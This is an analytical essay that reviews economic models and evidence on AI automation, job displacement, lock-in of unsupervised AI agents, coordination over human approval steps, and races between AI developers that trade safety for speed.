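Existing taxes may instead encourage automation. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective tax in the United States is 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. Part of what an American firm saves by automating is therefore tax it no longer pays, which isn't a saving for the country as a whole. Taxing the two more equally would remove that part of the incentive without the need to count automated tasks.

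### How much depends on the assumptions

The example's least realistic assumption is that workers spend half their income on their own sector's products. People who work for a payroll software company buy almost no payroll software. If the fraction is 1%, the gap shrinks from 28 points to about half a point. Grocers, landlords and carmakers lose the rest of the spending, so a monopolist in payroll software would have almost no reason to limit automation, and an agreement among payroll firms would not protect those other businesses. Falk and Tsoukalas say that modelling a single sector understates the problem, which is plausible for the economy as a whole. But firms in a typical industry would gain very little from restraint within that industry.

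Trade spreads the loss further. Some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, so foreign firms lose those sales. An exporter's customers also don't depend on local wages. A country that restrains automation is therefore in much the same position as a single firm that does so, because it bears the cost of restraint but shares the benefit with others.

In a whole economy, though, a central bank can replace some of the lost spending. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and owners save a growing share of their income as they get richer. If policy does not react, automation moves income from people who spend to people who save, sales fall, firms invest less, and the economy can fall into a slump with high unemployment. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, and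 workers eventually consume more than before because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. In the layoff model, a central bank that fully made up for lost sales would reduce ℓ to zero and remove the gap.

Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties. Automation at first reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages, and because employers are slow to cut pay, prices have to rise instead. Later, consumption may be so weak that only a negative interest rate would keep everyone employed, and the central bank may be unable to set one. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, but they recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts to help with both difficulties. Their results suggest that Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that only an automation tax can fix the problem holds for an economy without an active central bank.

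Owners' spending also offsets some of the loss. If owners spend half their profits in the sector, the five firms in the example automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%. Falling wages also narrow the gap, because they make people cheaper relative to AI. With a wage of 0.8, the gap is 22 points. The gap would close if wages fell to the cost of AI, but Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers would then have very little to spend whether or not they kept their jobs.

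Falling prices are a more serious problem for the model. In its basic version, AI and people produce the same amount per task, so automation leaves the sector's output unchanged. If spending falls by 10%, prices fall by 10%, and customers as a group buy as many goods as before. The owners have less money to spend elsewhere, but the monetary loss overstates what society has lost. In the main example, a government that used the model's accounting and gave a dollar of wages half the weight of a dollar of profit would ban automation altogether, even though automation destroys no goods and frees people to do other work. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure misses the benefit of lower prices when AI is more productive than people.

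If prices do not fall, firms sell fewer goods and the loss is real, as in Fornaro and Wolf's slump. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise their productivity over the next three years but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. This is weak evidence for the more worrying case, because firms may not foresee how competition will affect their prices.

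The result depends most on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the gap is zero. If automation raises total wages, the sign reverses. Each firm then gets only a fraction of the extra sales it creates, so firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, citing research in which laid-off workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But a sector's sales depend on everybody's wages, including the wages of people in new jobs that AI creates, such as building data centres and power supplies, so total wages could rise even if many displaced workers never earned as much again.

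### Evidence on jobs

So far, there is little sign of displacement on the scale the model requires. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll data up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others, so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines occurred mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

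The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. However, it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present it as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that it was a mistake to read the 2025 version of these results as an effect of AI. The figure is also hard to apply to the layoff model, because a young person who takes a job in a less exposed occupation instead of an exposed one widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other, but still earns and spends a wage.

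Unemployment figures are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same after including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed.

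Hiring in France follows a pattern similar to that in the American payroll data. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 contracts a year. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In a euro-area survey, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. These firms might be growing for other reasons, and might be taking business from rivals that cut jobs, so the survey result is compatible with a loss for the economy as a whole.

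The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, since firms' use of AI is recent and still modest. Employment data alone cannot show whether firms are automating against their joint interest. Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for profits that fall while firms lay off large numbers of people, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and banks' back offices. They accept that displacement has not reached the necessary scale, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a diagnosis of a current crisis.

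### Other shared costs

Much of the algebra applies to other harms from delegation. Let h be the total harm from each task a firm delegates, and b the fraction of that harm the firm bears. The firm delegates a share (s − bh)/k of its tasks. If it took everyone's losses into account, it would delegate a share (s − h)/k, and a charge of (1 − b)h per delegated task would bring it to that level. In the layoff model, b is 1/N. The payroll firm deciding which changes to check bore $500 of a $2,500 error, so its b was also one fifth. If it had to pay the other $2,000, it would check a change whenever everyone's losses justified checking.

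The result about the number of firms does not carry over to harms that fall entirely on outsiders. An employee with a wrong payslip loses the same amount whether there is one payroll company or fifty, and a monopolist has no more reason to prevent the error than a small firm. Firms also lose from each other's layoffs, so they have at least some interest in a common limit on those. As a group, they gain nothing from restraint when only outsiders are harmed, so pressure for a rule has to come from the people harmed.

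The formulas also assume that each delegated task does the same harm, however many tasks firms have already delegated. That is why a firm in the model can ignore its rivals' plans. If the harm is small up to some point and then rises sharply, a firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do, and a constant charge per task will be too high before that point and too low after it.

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models an economy in which each firm's automation shifts income from workers to owners and makes a successful revolt more likely. No firm takes that risk into account, but a state that represents the owners does, so it would like to limit automation. It can also reduce the risk by redistributing income or repressing political action. Unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the economy has very little capital, the state prefers repression, which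 allows firms to automate more. Putting one decision-maker in charge of a shared risk therefore helps other people only if the way it prefers to reduce that risk is also good for them.

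## Tipping points in the adoption of AI

In the layoff model, a firm's gain from automating does not depend on what its rivals do. In other settings, delegation often becomes more attractive as it spreads. A small change can then take a group from almost no delegation to almost complete delegation, and reversing the change may not bring the group back.

Speed can create a tipping point. Suppose a tax rule changes and every payroll firm has to update its software. When people approve the changes at every firm, the update takes about two days and customers accept the delay. Once most firms let AI agents ship the update within an hour, a firm that still takes two days starts to lose customers, so human approval costs it sales on top of the salaries it was already paying.

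Norms at work can do the same to individuals, as when people stop checking the AI's work to keep up with faster colleagues. Changes in tools can also have this effect. A bank that gets most of its enquiries from AI agents has a reason to improve its interface for agents and close its phone line, which makes it harder for customers without an agent to get an answer.

Hila calls it "delegation lock-in" when careful users accept AI output by default because they would otherwise fall behind the faster majority. In general, lock-in means that a state persists because leaving it has become difficult, even if another state would be better. Hila expects delegation lock-in to be unstable if errors multiply unnoticed and nobody can tell good products from bad ones.

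Delegation can also become less attractive as it spreads. If some customers will pay extra for payslips that a person has checked, the last firm still offering them has that market to itself. Hila describes a similar mixed outcome, in which a lasting minority of careful users prevents full lock-in. Such an outcome is possible only if customers can recognise careful work.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out how such processes unfold when people have different thresholds. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person finds it worthwhile to join. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one for each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

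If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, nobody will join the first rioter, and the riot ends after one broken window.

Let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or less. If a share r is acting now, the share acting in the next round is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Where it stops depends on the spread of the thresholds as well as their average. Granovetter considered groups whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people in 100 end up rioting when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly all of them do when it is slightly larger.

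This makes it risky to infer what people want from what they do. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Similarly, managers in two industries may care equally about errors even if all 100 firms in one industry drop human approval and only one firm in the other does.

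Universal adoption also doesn't prove that the adopters are happy with it. A firm with a threshold of 99 drops its approval step once 99 others have, because being the only one left is worse, but it might still prefer that nobody had started. It would also be a mistake to infer from a lack of adoption that nobody wants to adopt. If everyone in a group has a threshold of 1, each is eager to act as soon as one other member does, but nobody goes first.

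The example with one changed threshold is fragile because it assumes that people always follow their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people deviated from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, every cascade reached the whole group within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took ten rounds, while outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

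One cautious firm might delay a cascade for a long time in an industry of ten firms, but this is unlikely in a large industry, where some manager will probably try unsupervised agents on a whim.

### Evidence that people follow each other

Workers whose colleagues use AI may use it more even if their colleagues don't influence them. They may share a manager or do similar tasks, or their company may have bought everyone a licence in the same week. To measure peer effects, researchers have to change what some people see or do, then observe how others respond.

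In an experiment published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts randomly assigned visitors to separate copies of a music website, each of which displayed its own download counts. Different songs became hits in different copies. Macy and Evtushenko cite the experiment as evidence that early choices can make it hard to predict which cultural products become popular. One could run a comparable test for AI by giving an agent to randomly chosen members of some teams and measuring whether their colleagues then delegated more.

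The surveys and usage logs on AI agents discussed so far record how much people delegate but not how they react to one another's choices, so they cannot be used to locate a tipping point. The drop in reliance on automated checks that VentureBeat's surveys recorded in August 2026 hints that firms had not passed one, since locked-in firms would have found it hard to reduce that reliance so quickly.

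### Increasing returns and early accidents

Granovetter's people respond to how many others have acted. The economist Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied a choice between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose whichever technology pays them more at that moment:

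payoff = own liking for the technology + r × number of earlier adopters,

where r is the gain from each earlier adopter.

Suppose firms are choosing between supervised agents, whose work people approve, and unsupervised ones. Careful firms value supervised agents at 10 and unsupervised ones at 7.5, and hasty firms value them the other way round. Each earlier adopter adds 1, because tools improve and more staff know the system. One possible run goes like this:

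| Arrival | Type of firm | Payoff, supervised | Payoff, unsupervised | Adopters so far (supervised, unsupervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 10 | 7.5 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Hasty | 8.5 | 10 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Hasty | 8.5 | 11 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Careful | 11 | 9.5 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | Hasty | 9.5 | 12 | 2, 3 |
| 6 | Hasty | 9.5 | 13 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Hasty | 9.5 | 14 | 2, 5 |
| 8 | Careful | 12 | 12.5 | 2, 6 |

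The eighth firm is careful but chooses unsupervised agents, and so will every firm after it. With these numbers, a lead of three firms decides the market. If both types of firm are equally common, each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and the market is decided after nine firms have chosen, on average. If the first firm is careful, the chance that supervised agents win rises to two in three.

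Lock-in also makes the result expensive to reverse. In this run, a subsidy of just over 1.5 would persuade a careful firm to choose supervised agents at the ninth arrival. Twenty arrivals later, the subsidy would have to exceed 21.5. Arthur warned in an earlier version of the argument, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that small subsidies do nothing for a technology that the market has excluded, while large ones can drive out the dominant technology instead. The outcome therefore depends on the history of adoption as well as current costs. This property is called hysteresis, and it means that removing the cause of a change does not by itself reverse the change.

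Arthur noted, however, that two competing technologies can both survive if the gains from adoption level off. This could happen with AI agents if the tools for supervising them soon became good enough that more users added little.

### How often lock-in does harm

In another of Arthur's examples, the return from adopting technology A starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while the return from technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Everyone chooses A, because its return is always higher than the 4 that the first adopter of B would get. But if there are many adopters, they would have done better if they had all chosen B.

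In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody could profit by preventing this. If 100 adopters each receive the payoff available when they arrive, A yields 1,450 in total and B yields 1,750. (They give 2,090 for B, which seems to count 110 adopters.) An owner of B could therefore pay early adopters more than an owner of A could afford, and recover the money from later ones.

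Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of dependence on the past. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second, the choice looks like a mistake in hindsight, although nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option and could feasibly have reached it. Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing documentation that markets sustain errors of this third kind. Their standard for such an error resembles the third condition for an unchosen outcome, which is that a better alternative was within reach.

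Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is the contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and its rival VHS. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines then arrived with four hours of recording time against Betamax's two, and by mid-1979 they were outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Reviewers found no consistent difference in picture quality. This history contradicts the popular story that VHS won through an early lead despite being worse. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute Arthur's best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur called it manifestly inefficient for touch-typing, but they argue that the historical record does not support this.

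These objections are weaker for human oversight than for video recorders. Sony owned Betamax and could spend money promoting it, but nobody owns the practice of having a person approve changes. A company that sells review software might subsidise the practice, but its competitors would share the benefit. Rival owners would also compete only for what adopters are willing to pay, which leaves out the harm to the employees with wrong payslips. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) limits its finding to private markets and says that less is known about other settings. Arthur's model therefore shows that harmful lock-in is possible, but anyone who claims it has happened with AI has to identify the better alternative and explain why nobody could profit by offering it.

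### Which equilibrium a group reaches

In the payroll firms' coordination game, the firms each earn 5 if both keep the approval step and 3 if both drop it, but they may still not settle on keeping it. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or drop the step expects 3 from keeping it (the average of 5 and 1) and 3.5 from dropping it (the average of 4 and 3). Game theorists call dropping the step the risk-dominant choice.

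In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed how a little uncertainty can lead rational players to the risk-dominant choice. Suppose keeping the step brings a firm an extra profit of x, which may be negative, and each firm has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of x. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A firm whose estimate is below −1 drops the step whatever its rival does, because even if the rival keeps it, 5 + x is less than 4.
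2. A firm whose estimate is just above −1 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower, in which case the rival will drop the step. At even odds, keeping the step earns 3 + x and dropping it earns 3.5, so this firm drops it too.
3. A firm with a slightly higher estimate can work this out and reason in the same way, and so on up to an estimate of 0.5, where the two choices pay the same.
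4. A firm whose estimate is above 2 keeps the step whatever its rival does, and the same reasoning runs downwards from there until it also reaches 0.5.

When x is zero, as in the original game, both firms drop the step and earn 3 each, although both would be better off if they both kept it. An extra profit of slightly more than 0.5 would be enough to make them keep it, but keeping it would become a dominant strategy only if the extra profit were more than 2. A modest reward can therefore work in a coordination game if it arrives before firms settle on a strategy.

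The argument assumes that managers can follow a long chain of reasoning and trust their rivals to do the same, which is a lot to expect. It also assumes that each firm is unsure what the other has seen. If a regulator publicly announced the exact value of x, that uncertainty would disappear and both equilibria would be possible again.

Experiments give more direct evidence that groups can settle on the worse equilibrium. In 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly choose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking. Each person's pay rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own effort. Each person earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned $0.10.

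Nearly a third of the players chose an effort of 7 in the first round, and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and the lowest effort in each of the seven groups was 1. Yet when people played repeatedly with the same partner, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. The players in the large groups understood that high effort by everyone would pay more, but each had to rely on more than a dozen strangers.

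The payroll game illustrates why group size matters so much. Keeping the step is worthwhile for a firm only if the chance that others keep it too is at least two in three. A firm that has one rival and is 90% sure of it is well above that threshold. If the norm survives only when four rivals all keep the step, and the firm is 90% sure of each one independently, the chance is about 66%, just below the threshold, and the firm drops the step. Real norms can usually survive one careless firm, so the experiment is an unusually harsh test. It fits best where customers judge a whole industry by its worst product.

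### When delegation helps people cooperate

In some games, delegation moves groups towards the better equilibrium. One is the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must raise a certain amount to avoid a probable loss. In a standard version, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they raise 120 in total, they keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they have a 90% chance of losing it all.

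If everyone gives 2 a round, the group reaches the target and each person keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each person has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria, because one person cannot reach the target alone when nobody else gives, and a person whose contribution is needed loses more by withholding it than by paying.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people either chose a ready-made agent to play this game for them or programmed one themselves. Both forms of delegation significantly increased the share of groups that reached the target. Delegation probably helped because an agent follows the plan its owner chose at the start, whereas people who play for themselves may stop contributing in anger or fear when others give little in the early rounds.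 Even when people could revise their agents' programs between games, they kept aiming for the target and reacted less to an early failure than people who played without agents.

These results suggest that more delegation does not always make collective problems worse. But the agents followed simple rules that people had fixed in advance, whereas a company's AI agent may have broad instructions to increase sales. Firms might also get the benefit of commitment without AI, for example by signing a contract.

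The gains in the collective-risk experiments were also very unequal, which may be why most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves than delegate. In other experiments Han and colleagues review, delegation made people more dishonest, particularly when the agent's design let them get dishonest behaviour without explicitly asking for it. Other participants cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, and some exploited agents they expected to cooperate. An agent that keeps contributing whatever happens can help a group reach its target, but it gives the other players a reason to contribute less.

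## Races in which speed is bought with safety

The first payroll firm to drop its approval step won some contracts, and its rivals kept the rest. Companies developing advanced AI, by contrast, may be competing for something they cannot share. The first to build a system that outperforms people at most work might take most of the market, or give its country a lasting military advantage. In this section, a race is a contest in which whoever finishes first wins a prize and moving faster means being less safe.

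Delegation helps a developer finish first. If safety reviews take up one week in every eight, dropping them turns a 24-month project into a 21-month one. Letting AI systems do the research could save much more time, because an agent that runs experiments without waiting for a researcher's approval speeds up work on its successor, which can then work faster still. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that this makes research ten times as fast, for the same computing power, by the time AI surpasses human scientists in every field. But the developer also loses the people who might have noticed its systems going wrong.

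Much of the later work on AI races builds on a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a version in which each firm has a capability level and gives up some speed to be safer. The firm with the highest capability level minus safety level wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Firms also differ in enmity, or how much they mind a rival winning. A firm with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a firm with an enmity of 1 gives it no value.

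Suppose firm A is 0.1 ahead of firm B, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. If A wins with a safety level of s, B gets 0.5s. B could overtake A by choosing a safety level just below s − 0.1, for a payoff of about s − 0.1. This is better for B whenever s is above 0.2, so the highest safety level A can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4, A could choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and more enmity makes them worse. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that telling firms more about their position can increase the danger. For example, a firm that learns that a rival is right behind it has a reason to cut its safety work.

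### More competitors, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

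A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An industry has 100 units of resources, split equally among its firms. A firm's chance of arriving first is its share of what the industry spends on speed. Each unit that a firm spends on safety adds two percentage points to the chance that its own AGI is safe. A safe arrival earns the winner 100, and a disaster costs every firm 100, whoever caused it. If each firm does the best it can given what the others do, the results are:

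| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Safety spending per firm | Chance of disaster | Expected value of arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 40 | 20% | +60 |
| 3 | 25% | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 18 | 64% | −27 |
| 5 | 29% | 14 | 71% | −43 |

A firm's safety spending helps only if that firm arrives first. Each added competitor makes that less likely, so firms shift towards speed. In this example, however, most of the extra danger comes from dividing the safety work among firms. Five firms together still spend 71 units on safety, but each can rely only on its own 14. Sharing safety results would reduce this problem.

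With more than three firms, arriving first has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold for the number of firms in their own model. In the example with four firms, each expects to lose about 55, counting the chance that a rival wins. If only one firm stopped spending on speed, it would expect to lose 64, because it would still suffer from any disaster but could no longer win the prize. If all four stopped, they would lose nothing. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms that cannot avoid the catastrophe "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

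*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of when to invest under uncertainty. It identifies a "suicide region", in which competitive pressure makes firms invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money. This result depends on the winner taking nearly everything and on a disaster ruining everyone. If a disaster harmed only the firm that caused it, a firm could avoid that harm by staying out, and would do so once the prize was no longer worth the risk. This is why, in the model, well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment. If nobody would survive the disaster, the firm would presumably have to pay in advance, for example through insurance.

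One firm can sometimes improve the outcome by committing to caution. In the example with two firms, each spends 10 units on speed. If one binds itself to spend only 5, the other does best by cutting its spending to about 8, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The committed firm's expected payoff rises from 20 to 22, and its rival's rises to 38. The commitment has to be binding because once the rival has cut its spending, the committed firm would do better by raising its own to about 9.

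In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety changes direction at a critical market size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can put them into safety work as well as speed (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026), but they make it more dangerous in a crowded market. A limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI in a race between two firms while raising the chance of disaster.

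### When rivals can pace themselves

The firms in these models mostly choose their strategy once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia instead let firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Their model has two firms, each of which chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

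There is no danger until a firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is above the threshold, not on how close the other firm is.

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each one's profit therefore grows at α − β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which has to be greater than α − β or their total discounted profits would be infinite.

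Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up with, which in this model means staying on the threshold by moving at speed g. Suppose both firms start on the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant, λ. The value of each course, in years of current profit, is then:

- both pace forever: 1/(r − g(α − β)), because profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard;
- both race forever: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)), because profits grow faster but may end at any moment, which reduces their value in the same way as a higher discount rate.

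Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. They prefer to pace together when the hazard they avoid is at least as large as that loss.

For example, suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% and r is 15%, and firms that pace advance at half of full speed. Joint pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 years of current profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), which is also 10 if the hazard λ is 5% a year. If the hazard is higher, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

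This calculation compares two things the firms could do together. Each is an equilibrium only if no firm can gain by departing from it alone. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, and they find two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is again (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% in the example. If the hazard is below this cutoff, a firm that switches from pacing to racing earns at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. That is more than it earns by pacing, so pacing cannot last.

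The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 15%. It comes from the case where one firm is ahead and on the threshold while its rival races to catch up. By pacing for a moment, the leader avoids the hazard λ but falls short of full speed by 1 − g, and each unit of lost progress lowers its payoff by α. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by pacing even though its rival is racing, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms always to race. The lower cutoff contains α − β because both firms slow down together, which spares each of them some of the harm from the other's progress, a benefit the leader doesn't get when it slows down alone.

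| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 10% a year | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

At 10%, the firms are in a coordination game much like that of the payroll firms whose customers punish carelessness only while human approval is the norm. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other becomes the leader, and the slower firm loses profit without reducing the hazard.

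At a 3% annual risk of disaster, the firms would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement not to, so racing is not a trap for them. It may still be terrible for everyone else. Over 25 years of racing, the chance of a disaster is 53%, but the firms count only their own lost profits and discount them at 15% a year. Any pressure for restraint would have to come from the people who bear the other losses, as with errors in payslips.

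The outcome also depends on where the firms start. Suppose the hazard is 10% and both firms are already above the threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, but their existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. Pausing is worth more to them than racing only if the wait is shorter than about 3.2 years. If the wait is longer, they race, even though they would have kept pace with safety if they had started at the threshold.

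Besides making systems safer, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by pacing. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But a racing equilibrium can remain possible even if safety advances at almost full speed. This happens for some hazards that start at zero and rise steadily with the distance above the threshold.

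### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms can respond to each other in this model only because each sees what the other has built. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may find out about a burst of progress late. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes public and begins to affect profits and risk only when it is deployed. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race unnoticed for L and gain a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival may start racing once it notices, but if both firms then go at full speed, the rival never catches up.

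The longest delay at which pacing can be an equilibrium depends on the hazard. In the example, with a hazard of 10%, a firm gains from cheating only if the delay is longer than about 5.8 years. With a hazard of 6%, just above the lower cutoff, a delay of one year is enough for cheating to benefit the firm. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, as might happen when AI speeds up its own development, these limits would fall to about seven months and five weeks. Pacing can be an equilibrium at any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but it never is if the hazard is below the lower one. Joint racing is always possible when progress is hidden.

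In the 2016 model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals could increase the danger. Firms in that model choose their safety level only once, so they can use the information to decide how much safety to sacrifice but not to reward a rival's restraint. Over a longer race, firms can do both. Publishing that two firms are equally far along might frighten them into cutting safety, while proof that both are keeping to an agreement would help them keep to it.

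Openness can also have a drawback when firms are deciding who stops first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model of two firms that can stop developing for good but learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. Each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At the intermediate level, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

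Public statements by AI executives are consistent with this model. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. A better test would be whether a firm stays slow when it could secretly speed up.

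### How people and language models play

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants played competing companies. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more per round (2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one). The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the two split if they were level.

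A player who won or tied could still lose everything in a setback if they had made unsafe choices. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds they had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always played safe would get 59 each. If both always played unsafe, each could expect about 61 with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%.

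Even at 90%, though, a player could gain by occasionally choosing unsafe. A player who did so once in nine rounds against a rival who always played safe would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99 instead of 59. Players in all three groups often chose unsafe.

The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players were no more cautious with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict how often they played unsafe. Unsafe play in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from that in the other two groups, but a figure caption in the paper and the signs in its regressions indicate opposite directions for the difference.

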